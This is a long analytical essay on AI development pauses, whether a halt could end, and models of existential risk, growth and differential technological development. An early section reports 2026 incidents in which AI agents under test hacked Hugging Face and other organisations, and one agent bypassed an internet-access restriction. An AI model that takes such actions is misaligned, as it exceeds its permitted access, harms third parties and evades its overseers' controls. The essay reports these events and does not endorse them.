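Cappelen and colleagues suggest that an accident could change people's minds, but only if it were large, clearly the fault of an AI system, and hard to blame on a flaw that engineers could simply correct. Such an accident is less likely than a small one, which is likely to happen but would not persuade people.

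### The pauses of 2026

An accident of this kind happened in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its AI agents, which can carry out long tasks on their own. The agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated independently and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during its own tests.

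OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work, as they explained in *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) and *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026).

| Company | What it stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, for models it was preparing to release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned project of that kind | Until 28 August |
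| Anthropic | Outside tests of hacking skills, and riskier training exercises | Several weeks for the training exercises |
| OpenAI | Most remaining work on its most capable models, from late September | Until it is confident in additional safeguards |

OpenAI began the last of these pauses after further incidents. According to the Press Trust of India, an agent in training had bypassed a restriction on internet access and questioned an outside chatbot. The Associated Press linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites during the summer.

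AI systems clearly caused the accidents, but engineers could treat the causes as faults to repair. The companies therefore paused to improve their safeguards rather than give up the technology, much as Cappelen and colleagues would expect. OpenAI began releasing its new model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six days after it restarted the largest project.

Competitors did not wait during OpenAI's September pause. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on the 30th. Anthropic had already weakened its commitment to stop. Semafor reported in February that the company would now pause for lack of adequate safeguards only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

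On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace and that governments cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed only to the first, which it could do alone. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry should slow down and also promised to admit evaluators. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

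The US government did not provide the coordination that the companies lacked. President Trump said in late September that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News. On 29 September he and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord that no court can enforce. It provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee on safety.

The United States and China agreed that month to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold regular talks, with the next exchange due by November. MIRI lists secure contacts between American and Chinese officials as an early step towards its proposed agreement, well before any limits on training. The two governments have therefore completed a small part of one step, and neither has promised to restrict what its companies build.

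These events show that a company can stop dangerous work quickly when it controls the work and can see the damage. They are much weaker evidence of how a worldwide halt would end, because OpenAI and Anthropic needed nobody's permission to resume and had customers and investors waiting.

### How a pause can go wrong

Bostrom lists 14 ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm beyond delaying the benefits of AI.

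| Stage | What could go wrong |
|---|---|
| The campaign | Governments realise how much AI matters and compete harder. Companies and officials close ranks against safety researchers. Some campaigners turn violent and the debate becomes polarised. Nobody pauses, no disaster follows, and people stop listening to warnings. |
| The design | The pause comes too early, which makes people less willing to pause again. The rules add paperwork without reducing the danger. An exemption for national security moves the work into the military. |
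| While it lasts | Development moves underground or to less careful countries. Members cheat or accuse each other of cheating. The economy shrinks and people fight over what is left. Everyone stays exposed to dangers that better AI could reduce. The enforcers make the world more totalitarian. |
| The end | Chips and algorithms have improved in the meantime, so AI suddenly leaps ahead. Or the pause never ends. |

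One supporter of a pause replied that several of these are pauses that fail to stop AI, so they give no reason to prefer going faster. He added that the world economy had done well without advanced AI, and that controls on nuclear material have not produced a global dictatorship. He also argued that a proper pause would stop work on chips and algorithms, so AI would not leap ahead when the pause ended.

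The last reply is right about a pause that includes the research restrictions Scher and colleagues want. But each measure that prevents evasion also makes it harder to get out of a pause that has lasted too long. Bostrom considers an international prohibition the kind of pause most likely to become permanent, because under tight enforcement nobody could continue development. He is less worried about a leading developer that pauses to use its head start for extra precautions, since that pause ends when a competitor catches up. OpenAI's pauses were roughly of this kind, although it is unclear how much of a lead it had.

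Scher and colleagues accept that governments could misuse the agreement's tracking of chips and researchers, but argue that the present course is more likely to end in tyranny because one to ten people might control the first superintelligence. If the only choices are their agreement and a race, this is a good reason to prefer the agreement, but it doesn't show that the agreement would end on time.

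### Agreeing to start again

Bostrom uses the term "permaban" for a brief moratorium that becomes a lasting one. His objection to it in that paper rests on the interests of people alive today, who would lose the chance of longer lives through superintelligence. He describes two ways a pause could continue indefinitely without anyone deciding to make it permanent.

People might postpone the launch year after year, each time sincerely intending to go ahead the next year. Or the people in charge might always be young and healthy enough to gain by waiting a few more decades, because others of the same age would replace them as they grew older. Bostrom thinks competition would normally end such delays, but he worries more about a single dominant power or an international body that could choose the date.

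The supporter who answered Bostrom's list said that a real pause would end when the world agreed to end it. That agreement may be hard to get. In the treaty on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website, a majority of a 15-member council can change technical limits, but any member state can block a change to the treaty's basic purpose. In MIRI's agreement, the United States and China would both have to consent.

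Suppose that each government favours resuming advanced AI development half of the time, and that their opinions change independently every five years. If any one of ten governments could resume alone, at least one would favour doing so 99.9% of the time. If all ten had to agree, they would do so about once in 5,000 years. If only the United States and China had to agree, they would do so about once in 20 years, so the number of vetoes matters more than how cautious each government is.

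Real governments would look at the same evidence, and a convincing demonstration of safety might persuade them all at the same time. But a strict ban could prevent anyone from producing that demonstration. Bostrom expects safety research to progress fastest once researchers can study the actual system, and the ban would forbid them to build it. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift the restrictions after researchers had spent years solving safety problems and agreed that their methods would work on superintelligence. That could happen only if lessons from weaker systems carry over to much stronger ones.

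Governments might also agree that AI had become safe but still disagree about who should build it. Scher and colleagues mention a globally monitored project as another possible condition, which would require rivals to agree on how to share control of an extremely powerful technology. Either could prefer the halt to a world led by the other.

The treaty on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website would let a country that lost patience withdraw with 12 months' notice. The country would first have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment, and the remaining members could still attack it if it resumed developing advanced AI. This might hold back a small country, but North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built a bomb despite sanctions, and a great power would be much harder to restrain. The American–Soviet treaty of 1987 on intermediate-range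 missiles also had unlimited duration, and it ended in 2019 when the United States withdrew, accusing Russia of cheating.

Stronger enforcement would make withdrawal harder. The annotations to the treaty suggest that the United States and China could install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's data centres, or fit every new chip with a lock that needs regular approval from several countries. Dismantling the chip industry would go further, but Scher and colleagues think a country could rebuild what it needed in perhaps a decade or more. The scientific papers and the many models that people have already downloaded would still exist. An AI ban could therefore last thousands of years only if somebody kept enforcing it.

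Cappelen and colleagues suggest that leaders could prohibit more powerful AI because it threatened an order that favoured them. Such leaders would gain nothing by admitting that the danger had passed, and if lifting the ban required consensus, they could keep it in force by refusing to agree.

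## What a lasting halt would do to survival and to the value of the future

An irreversible ban on advanced AI might still be worth having if it kept humanity alive, and a halt to all research would also prevent other dangerous inventions. But nuclear weapons and the ability to engineer viruses already exist, and they would remain dangers for as long as the halt lasted.

State risk accumulates with the time people spend in a dangerous condition, such as a world with nuclear arsenals. Transition risk comes from making a change, such as using a new technology for the first time, and doesn't depend on how long people waited to make it. A permanent halt would avoid future transition risk, but state risk would keep accumulating.

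### Living with present dangers

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, modelled how the speed of technological progress affects humanity's chance of survival. They write δ(A) for the yearly hazard, or chance of catastrophe, when technology is at level A. By catastrophe they mean extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of human welfare, so stagnation is not a catastrophe in itself. The cumulative hazard is

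X = ∫ δ(A) / (dA/dt) dA

where dA/dt is the speed at which technology improves. The chance of never suffering a catastrophe is exp(−X). Each level of technology adds its yearly hazard multiplied by the time people spend there, so passing through a dangerous level twice as fast halves the danger it adds.

If technology stops permanently at a level where the annual hazard is constant and above zero, the hazard added up over all time (X) is infinite and the chance of surviving forever is zero. At 0.1% a year, humanity would have a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 years and a 0.005% chance of surviving 10,000. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use about 0.1% for the present day, taken from the economist Nicholas Stern's 2007 review of climate change. That figure is a conventional assumption, not a measurement, but with a lower constant hazard humanity could expect to survive longer and still not forever.

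Now suppose that technology grows by 2% a year and that the hazard falls with the square of A, so that doubling technology cuts the hazard to a quarter. The hazard then shrinks by about 4% a year. Over the whole future, the cumulative hazard is 0.001/0.04, or 0.025, which gives humanity a 97.5% chance of never suffering a catastrophe. With 1% growth, the chance would still be 95%. A 100-year halt followed by a return to 2% growth would lower the chance from 97.5% to 88%, and a 1,000-year halt would lower it to 36%.

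Progress can also be too slow to save humanity even if it never stops. In Charles Jones's growth model, a constant population keeps improving technology, but ever more slowly. If the hazard started at 0.1% and fell with the square of technology as before, humanity would have a 57% chance of surviving 10,000 years but only a 5% chance of surviving a million. Aschenbrenner warned in the paper's first version, in 2020, that catastrophe might be unavoidable if the returns to research diminish quickly and bigger economies are much more dangerous.

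A collapse would also change the risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returns the world to its condition in 1924. Life might be safer at first, but people would presumably develop nuclear weapons and dangerous biotechnology again. If each repetition of the past century carried a 10% chance of catastrophe, humanity would have a 12% chance of surviving 20 repetitions. A collapse without recovery could be much safer, because farmers without industry can't build such weapons. If only natural disasters threatened them, with a one in 870,000 chance of wiping them out each year, they would survive for 870,000 years on average.

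### Why the danger might fall

It may seem naive to expect technology to make the world safer when it has probably done the opposite over the past century. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's reason for expecting it is that richer people will pay more for safety. In their model, people consume a share x of what technology allows and give up the rest to reduce risk. The hazard is proportional to

A^α x^β

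In the main example, α is 1 and β is 2. Doubling technology then doubles the danger if people keep consuming the same share. But if they consume only the same amount as before, the share x halves, which on its own would cut the danger to a quarter. Combined with the doubling from technology, this leaves the danger at half its original level.

People with little to consume would rather have more goods than more safety. As they get richer, extra goods matter less to them and they have more to lose, so they spend more on safety. The hazard therefore rises and later falls, as some economists think pollution does when countries grow rich. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an existential risk Kuznets curve, after the economist Simon Kuznets.

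The hazard falls fast enough for long-run survival to be possible only if doubling people's consumption more than halves the value they get from an extra dollar. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that doubling consumption cuts this value by about 65%, in line with common estimates. In their simulation, the hazard starts falling about 25 years from now, and humanity has a 65% chance of long-run survival. Jumping ten years ahead would raise that chance by 0.7 percentage points. By the same arithmetic, a ten-year halt today would lower it by about 0.6 points, and a 1,000-year halt would reduce it to 24%.

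Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose some of the numbers to make the curve easy to see, so 65% is not a forecast. They also assume that governments make the best possible trade-off between safety and consumption, though they acknowledge that other researchers think actual policy is far from optimal. In a revised version of the paper (2025), they conclude that the growth rate that minimises risk is "typically positive and may easily be high".

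### When stopping could be safer

The argument for progress is weaker if safety improves by itself. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which technology always adds danger, while policies that protect people improve with time at a pace that technology doesn't affect. In a version with smaller numbers, the hazard after t years is

0.001 × A × (1 + t/100)^(−2)

If the level of technology, A, stays at its present value of 1, humanity has a 90% chance of surviving forever. If A grows as the square root of 1 + t/100, the chance falls to 82%, and if A grows as (1 + t/100)^1.5, the chance is zero.

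A world without research could perhaps reduce the yearly danger for a while by dismantling weapons and settling old conflicts. But for a permanent halt to be safe, that danger would have to keep falling towards zero without any new tools. Natural disasters would also keep it above a minimum that no treaty could remove.

Transition risk gives a stronger reason to stop. Suppose humanity has 100 dangerous experiments ahead, each with a 1% chance of killing everyone. Its chance of surviving them all is 37%, whether it does one a week or one a century. If it stops for good after 50, its chance of survival rises to 61%.

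The speed of development matters if experiments are more dangerous when people run several at once, perhaps because nobody has time to learn from one before starting the next. In the example below, the rest of technological development at today's speed would add 0.1 of state risk and 0.4 of transition risk to the cumulative hazard. Doubling the speed would halve the state risk and double the transition risk.

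| Speed of progress | State risk | Transition risk | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice today's | 0.05 | 0.8 | 43% |
| Today's | 0.1 | 0.4 | 61% |
| Half of today's | 0.2 | 0.2 | 67% |
| A tenth of today's | 1 | 0.04 | 35% |
| A hundredth of today's | 10 | 0.004 | 0.005% |

Slowing down by half is best in this example, but slowing almost to a stop is worse than any other choice. The revised paper makes the general point that transition risk may limit how fast progress should be, but the safest speed stays above zero as long as there is any state risk. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business commentary, quotes this passage but goes too far in concluding that people should express caution by steering progress and never by slowing it, since slowing by half helps in this example.

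The precautions people take may also depend on how fast science advances. Monitoring wastewater for new pathogens protects against the risks of many experiments at once, so it costs less per experiment when progress is fast. Protective equipment doesn't offer this saving, because each laboratory needs its own.

A commenter quoted in *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to x risk and growth* objects that stagnation might be better if the danger ahead rises very high before it falls. If stagnation is certain to be fatal and progress is not, this objection is wrong in the very long run, but it can be right for much longer than anybody plans ahead. The table shows how long a halt would give the better chance of being alive if progress carried a given total risk soon and led to complete safety afterwards.

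| Total risk from continuing | Halt with a hazard of 0.1% a year | 0.01% a year | 1 in 870,000 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 105 years | 1,050 years | 92,000 years |
| 50% | 690 years | 6,900 years | 600,000 years |
| 90% | 2,300 years | 23,000 years | 2 million years |

So a great deal depends on how dangerous the present world is, and estimates differ widely. *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who thinks that without AI there is a more than 50% chance that people will be dead or heading for economic ruin within a century. If all of that risk were risk of extinction, it would be about 0.7% a year. The essay responds that restrictions on nuclear power probably slowed American growth for 45 years without causing a catastrophe, because other industries kept innovating. This is reasonable evidence about a ban on one technology, but in a general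 halt no other industries would keep innovating.

Stopping a technology can also make the present more dangerous. *Safe Stasis Fallacy* points out that campaigns against nuclear power did not reduce the demand for electricity, so people burned more coal. A halt would similarly leave people dependent on whatever polluting or vulnerable technologies they had when it began.

### What a pause in science would gain and lose

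The economist Matt Clancy considers much smaller changes in the speed of research. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy 2024) compares the gains in health and income from science with the harm it could do by helping more people engineer deadly viruses. He calls the period when they can do so the "time of perils". A pause would postpone both the gains and the danger.

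Postponing the danger helps most if something other than science will end it. If the perils would begin in 2040, and AI developed outside universities would provide a defence in 2050, pausing science for a year would shorten the dangerous period from ten years to nine. If scientists had to develop the defence, the pause would delay both dates by a year and the period would still last ten years. Clancy also considers two extreme cases, one in which the perils begin at once unless science pauses immediately, and one in which it is too late to prevent them.

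He finds that the benefits of science easily outweigh the danger as long as civilisation itself is not at stake. The new dangers would cancel out the benefits only if they killed about an extra 0.15% of the population each year, or 12 million people in a world of eight billion. He takes his forecasts from a tournament in which 170 people debated questions about existential risk. Half were subject experts and half were superforecasters, people with a good record on short-term predictions. They forecast far fewer extra deaths than 12 million a year.

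Clancy's result is much less clear once he includes extinction, because the experts' estimate of the yearly risk was 140 times the superforecasters'. In one version of his model, speeding up science is a mistake under the experts' estimate if the long-run future is worth more than 100 years of today's social welfare. If that threshold is inversely proportional to the risk, it would be about 14,000 years under the superforecasters' estimate. Clancy leans towards the superforecasters, but he has little evidence to settle the matter, since nobody can check a forecast of extinction.

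Longtermists usually value the future at far more than either threshold. Bostrom's most conservative estimate assumes that a billion people could live on Earth for another billion years, which equals 125 million years of life per person alive today. Anyone who accepts this estimate should give almost no weight to the ordinary costs and benefits in Clancy's model and ask only whether faster science raises or lowers the total chance of extinction.

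### Is stagnation as bad as extinction?

Even if humanity survived a halt for a very long time, it might miss most of what it could have achieved. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom estimated that every second of delay in settling the nearby galaxies wastes the potential for about 10^14 human lives. Because the galaxies will last for billions of years, he concluded that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. On this view, a permanent halt would lose nearly all of the future's potential value, but a 1,000-year halt would lose almost none of it if people survived and then resumed development.

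Mature technology would let people use matter and energy much more efficiently, and settling space would give them far more of both. Bostrom argued in 2013 that permanent stagnation is therefore comparable in seriousness to extinction. The table compares his lower estimates with a stagnant world of eight billion people that lasts for a billion years.

| What humanity could otherwise achieve | Years of life | Share that the stagnant world achieves |
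|---|---|---|
| The same population on Earth for the same time | 8 × 10^18 | All of it |
| Biological people throughout the reachable universe | At least 10^34 | Less than one part in 10^15 |
| Computer emulations of human minds | At least 10^54 | Less than one part in 10^35 |

Critics answer with a thought experiment in which technology improves for one more decade and then stops forever. By then doctors can cure Alzheimer's, diabetes and heart disease, and people live to 95 on average. Eight billion people at a time live like this for a billion years, until the sun makes the Earth uninhabitable. More than 80 quadrillion people would have lived in good conditions, and it seems strange to put their history in the same class as everyone dying next year.

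The thought experiment leaves out the danger that Trammell and Aschenbrenner describe. This world would need an annual hazard of less than one in 1.4 billion to have even odds of lasting a billion years. With an annual hazard of one in 870,000, about 73 trillion people would live before the end, and with 0.1%, about 84 billion. Even 84 billion lives would be far better than immediate extinction, so the critics are right that stagnation could contain an enormous amount of value. Bostrom can accept this, because he compares stagnation with what humanity would have lost.

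How much a lasting halt would lose depends on three things, the first of which is whether people would ever settle space. If they would have stayed on Earth anyway, a halt need not reduce the number of lives. Some people who would be content with a plateau make an exception for space, because if humanity can never leave the Earth, it will die with it. A general halt today would not satisfy them, since nobody can yet build a settlement elsewhere that would survive without supplies from Earth.

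Another question is whether it is good to create additional happy people. Bostrom assumes that it is, and that two equally good lives are worth twice as much as one. Someone who cares about how well people live but not how many there are would see no loss in galaxies staying empty.

The remaining question is how much better life could become. If extinction is worth nothing and a stagnant world would last as long as an advanced one, the highest risk of extinction worth accepting to escape stagnation is

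1 − (value of stagnation)/(value of maturity)

If technology would only make the same number of lives twice as good, the highest extinction risk worth accepting for it is 50%. If it would make them 10% better, the highest acceptable risk is about 9%. With Bostrom's figures for the settlement of space, almost any risk short of certain extinction would be acceptable, which many people would take as a reason to doubt this way of comparing expected value.

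*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) considers whether a benevolent planner would build AI that could replace all human labour but might kill everyone. If nobody can remove the risk entirely, the planner may prefer never to build it. This conclusion changes only if people's welfare can keep rising without limit as they get richer. The planner values wealth for the welfare it brings, so if those benefits level off, greater wealth is poor compensation for the risk of extinction.

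On some moral views, a halt would be a partial loss. The philosopher Robert Adams, whom Bostrom quotes, regards humanity's future as a shared project that includes science, art, a more just society and the lives of our descendants. A permanent halt would end the scientific part of this project, but people could continue the rest.

Some longtermists apply Bostrom's comparison to AI. They reason that humanity will achieve none of its potential if AI kills everyone, and might achieve only 0.0000001% of it if fear of AI leads to stagnation. Compared with a future that achieved half, these outcomes are almost equally bad, so they think that never developing advanced AI would be a serious moral failure. Their argument assumes that AI is practically necessary for settling space and that very large populations are very valuable. Someone who accepts both assumptions can still favour a long pause,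 because on this view a delay loses very little of the future's value. The argument is an objection only to the risk that the pause never ends, but if it is right, that risk is nearly as bad as an equal risk of extinction.

### If only people alive today count

The length of a halt matters much more to those who are already alive. Bostrom's 2026 paper on superintelligence considers only their interests. Without superintelligence, he assumes, they have 40 years left on average. With it, medicine might keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. About 0.07% of healthy young adults die each year, and at that constant rate people would live for another 1,400 years on average. If launching superintelligence kills everyone with probability x, it raises life expectancy when

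(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

so any risk below about 97% is worth taking if the only alternative is never to launch. The limit falls to 33% if superintelligence adds only 20 years to people's lives. It also falls if people care less about the distant future. With constant death rates and a discount rate of 3% a year, the limit for the 1,400-year case is about 44%.

In the more realistic case where waiting makes AI safer, Bostrom finds that the best delay is usually less than ten years. Both very fast and very slow progress on safety favour an early launch, because people either don't need to wait long or gain little by waiting. Longer delays are best when the initial risk is very high and progress is slow. If the risk is extreme and hardly falls, never launching is best.

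How patient one should be depends heavily on whom one counts. With a 20% chance of disaster, existing people gain from waiting another year only if it lowers the risk by about 1.9 percentage points, because one in 40 of them would die in the meantime. For someone who cares only about humanity's long-run survival, and puts the background hazard at 0.1% a year, a reduction of 0.08 percentage points is enough. *Astronomical Waste* treats a permanent halt as incomparably worse than a 100-year one, but the two are almost the same for existing people, because nearly all of them would die before the 100-year halt ended.

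Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) noted in slides for a January 2025 talk that concern for the near future can also be a reason to slow technology down, because faster progress may raise the danger at first. Bostrom reaches a different answer mainly because he expects superintelligence to stop people dying of old age.

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström finds it reckless of Bostrom to publish an analysis that leaves out future generations and postpone the one that includes them. He also argues that people want more than a long and pleasant life. Most, he says, would be appalled by a 95% chance of everyone dying soon, whatever they were offered in return, and many care about what happens after their own death.

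Adding that concern to Bostrom's calculation lowers the highest acceptable risk a good deal. If people value the survival of humanity as much as 1,000 extra years of their own lives, and humanity would survive without superintelligence, the limit falls from 97% to 57%. If they value it as much as 10,000 years, the limit is 12%. But humanity might also go extinct under a permanent halt, and the more likely that is, the closer the limit comes to Bostrom's original figure.

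Häggström also objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. He accepts that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but thinks developers should at least have the support of a solid majority of the world's population before they take such a risk. By the same standard, a government that wanted a permanent halt would need the consent of the people who hoped the forbidden research would extend their lives.

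## What the chance of a halt implies for steering technology

When a government proposes to cut funding for a field because of what the research might lead to, scientists often reply that the cut would be futile. They argue that if a technology is feasible, somebody will develop it anyway, and that the more powerful it is, the surer this becomes. In chapter 14 of *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom points out that hardly anyone uses this argument against an increase in funding, although it would work just as well there, because the extra money would achieve nothing if researchers abroad were going to make the discovery regardless.

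People still make this argument. For example, the Mindplex opinion piece *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* (2025) calls the Statement on Superintelligence an "ultimately futile attempt to halt the march of technological progress".

Bostrom accepts that the completion conjecture may be true but denies that this would make policy pointless. *Differential Technology Development* (Wen, 2024) quotes his reply that, besides whether a technology is developed, it matters "when it is developed, by whom, and in what context". Governments can influence all three through funding and regulation.

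### What the conjecture leaves open

The conjecture is about which capabilities humanity eventually has, and they can arrive in any order. Bostrom supports it by arguing that neglected research eventually becomes easy. This applies to any field, so choosing which fields to neglect changes when capabilities arrive but not which ones humanity eventually has. How people benefit or suffer from them may still depend on the order, as well as on laws, culture and luck.

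Anders Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, imagines two histories in which humanity gets the same technologies as in ours, but in a different order. He sees no strong reason why people had to start crossing oceans before they had vaccines, which could have prevented the epidemics that devastated the Americas. If people had built space rockets before they discovered radioactivity, there might now be settlements beyond the Earth, and a nuclear war would be less likely to kill everyone.

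Suppose a dangerous technology arrives ten years before the defence against it, and the risk of catastrophe is 2% a year in between. The total risk is then about 18%. Bringing the defence forward by five years cuts it to about 10%, and so does delaying the dangerous technology by five years. Delaying both by five years leaves the total risk at about 18%, because the gap between them is still ten years.

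### Differential technological development

Bostrom proposed differential technological development in *Existential Risks* in 2002, in a passage that Nielsen reprints with comments. Bostrom argued that nobody could fully enforce a ban on a technology in a world with many independent powers and limited surveillance. An imperfect ban may be good enough for chemicals that destroy ozone, but a single breach could be fatal if the ban covers nanobots that copy themselves in the wild. He therefore recommended slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies.

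In biotechnology, this meant promoting vaccines, drugs, protective equipment and sensors, and delaying biological weapons for as long as possible. In nanotechnology, it meant deploying defences before many powers could attack. Bostrom also wanted superintelligence to come early because it could speed up work on those defences, whereas nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer. Nielsen objects that superintelligence would make matters worse if it helped attackers more than defenders. He suspects few people today would count building superintelligence as an example of the principle.

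Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, developed the idea for governments, companies and funders. Their model is clean energy, which people promoted so that it would replace more harmful technologies. They distinguish three ways in which one technology can reduce the risks of another, and Sandberg, who is one of them, gives examples in his own chapter:

- Safety technologies modify the dangerous technology. Since the 1960s, for example, American nuclear weapons have had locks that open only with a code.
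- Defensive technologies leave the dangerous technology as it is but limit the harm. Seat belts and airbags do this for cars.
- Substitutes provide the same benefit with less risk, like the chemicals that replaced those that were destroying the ozone layer.

Officers resented the nuclear locks, so the armed forces were slow to install them and may have set the codes to all zeros. Sandberg concludes that safety technologies often do little good if people add them late.

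The paper's first version, *Differential technology development* (2022), proposed a "principle" of delaying risky technologies. The revised version calls the approach one lens among others and says it may be beneficial to "delay or halt" such technologies. The addition of "halt" matters because delaying a technology is compatible with the completion conjecture, while halting it permanently requires an exception to the conjecture or an end to research in general.

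Others have since taken up the idea. The AI Objectives Institute draws heavily on the paper in its plans for directing AI towards uses that benefit humanity. *Beyond Defensive Technology* mentions it alongside "def/acc" (defensive acceleration), an approach set out in 2023 by Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. Perhaps the clearest application is in encryption. A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break nearly all the codes now in use, so before anyone has built one, security agencies and companies are introducing codes that should resist it.

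### If a halt might come first

So far, the case for changing the order has assumed that research continues. Now let c be the yearly chance that a general halt begins and never ends. If a dangerous technology is due in T years and only a halt can stop it, the chance that it ever arrives is

exp(−cT)

The table shows what happens if a government delays a technology by 20 years when it would otherwise have arrived in 50.

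| Yearly chance of a permanent halt | Chance of arrival without the delay | With the delay | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 99.0% | 98.6% | 0.4 |
| 0.2% | 90% | 87% | 3.5 |
| 2% | 37% | 25% | 12 |
| 10% | 0.7% | 0.1% | 0.6 |

If a halt is very unlikely, the technology nearly always arrives in spite of the delay. If a halt is very likely, it nearly always comes before the technology's original date, so the delay was unnecessary. A delay of d years prevents the most when

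c = ln(1 + d/T)/d

which is about 1.7% a year in this example. For short delays, the formula gives roughly 1/T, so a delay is most likely to prevent a technology that is due at about the time one expects a halt.

But 1.7% a year would mean an even chance of a permanent halt within 41 years, which is far more than the evidence supports. MacAskill's one-in-three chance of a long stagnation this century is about 0.4% a year when spread over 100 years, and he expects most such stagnations to end. If one in 20 of them never ended, c would be about 0.02%, and the 20-year delay would prevent the technology in only about one case in 250. A government that delays a technology should therefore do so mainly for what people can accomplish in the meantime.

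A halt that comes just in time to stop the dangerous technology also stops everything else that people had not yet invented. Such an escape is therefore worth little to someone who regards permanent stagnation as nearly as bad as extinction, but more to someone who could accept a stagnant world, because humanity would enter it having taken one fewer deadly risk.

### What humanity would have when research stopped

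The formula also applies to technologies that protect people. With c at 2%, a defence that is due in 80 years has a 20% chance of arriving, and bringing it forward to 60 years raises the chance to 30%. With c at 0.2%, the same change raises the chance from 85% to 89%. Leaving a defence until last merely delays it if research is certain to continue, but if research might stop, people may never get it.

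A halt would do most harm if it came after a dangerous technology had arrived but before the defence. People would then face the danger for as long as the halt lasted, and with a constant yearly risk they would eventually suffer a catastrophe. If h is that yearly risk and g is the gap in years between the two technologies, the chance of catastrophe is

1 − exp(−(h + c)g)

The chance of a halt therefore has the same effect as increasing the yearly danger. In the earlier example, where h is 2% and the gap is ten years, the total risk rises from 18% to 20% if c is 0.2%, and to 33% if c is 2%. This assumes that people can still use the dangerous technology after the halt, which might be false if a collapse destroys the weapon as well as the laboratories working on the defence.

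Slowing all research to half speed would double the gap. Even with no chance of a halt, the risk of catastrophe would rise from 18% to 33%, and with c at 2% it would rise from 33% to 55%. So it matters a great deal whether a policy slows one dangerous technology or everything, including the defence.

A possible halt also changes an argument about progress in general. The reference entry *Differential technological development* quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who presents a case for valuing all progress because it has helped people live better and cope with new problems. He answers that progress will eventually reach its limits, so speeding it up mostly brings forward an end point that humanity would have reached anyway. He assumes that nothing stops research first. If technological maturity is 300 years away and the annual chance of a halt, c, is 0.2%, humanity has a 55% chance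 of reaching maturity. Getting there 30 years sooner would raise that chance to 58%.

Reducing the chance of a halt would do much more. If c fell to 0.1%, the chance of reaching maturity would be 74%. But if a government delayed maturity by 20 years with measures that also raised c to 0.3%, the chance would drop to 38%. The delay alone would lower it only to 53%. When research is slowed deliberately, the delay therefore matters less than whether the agencies and habits created by the slowing measures could later stop research altogether.

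### Four kinds of policy

How well a policy works depends on whether research is certain to continue, might halt without anyone deciding to stop it, or could halt because people choose to stop.

| Policy | Research will continue | Research might halt | People can choose to halt research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the order | People spend less time without a defence | They are also less likely to miss the defence forever | They have better technology if they decide to stop |
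| Delaying one technology | It arrives later, and people may be better prepared | A halt occasionally prevents it | People have longer to decide whether to stop |
| Banning one technology | The ban probably becomes a long delay | The ban has to hold only until research stops | The ban could become permanent, or grow into a general halt |
| Protecting the ability to resume | It matters mainly for bans and pauses | Some permanent halts become temporary | People can correct a mistaken halt, but also break a wise one |

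Developing defences earlier is useful in all three cases and needs less agreement than a ban or a delay. Sandberg notes that the unilateralist's curse helps here, because a single funder can be enough to get a defence developed. If 20 funders each independently have a 10% chance of backing a project, there is an 88% chance that at least one will.

It is hard to say how much a funder can speed up a technology. The Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme probably brought their technologies forward by a decade or more, but they were part of arms races and used a noticeable share of a superpower's budget. Solar power is a more encouraging example. The price of solar panels has fallen by about 20% with every doubling of the total number shipped, so governments that paid for early panels made later ones cheaper for everyone.

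The value of delay depends on how well people use the time. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) gives two reasons to introduce a technology gradually. People can learn whether it is harmful before they use it on a large scale, and they can prepare laws and safeguards. But delay can increase the danger. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models rules for pacing AI. When safety research was a quarter as productive as in the main version of the model, a ceiling on risk raised the chance of catastrophe by about 20 percentage points. To stay below the ceiling, developers had to go so slowly that a smaller danger, lasting many more months, added up to a larger total. However, the comparison depends on how one adjusts the danger when safety research is less productive.

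A long delay to one technology also gives others time to arrive. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) argues that delaying advanced AI by another year might reduce total risk, but that a delay of hundreds or thousands of years probably wouldn't. Eventually, another year of safety research would reduce the danger from AI by less than the risk that somebody invents another deadly technology that year, such as self-replicating nanotechnology. This is a good objection to a long ban on AI alone, but it doesn't apply to a general halt, which would prevent the nanotechnology too.

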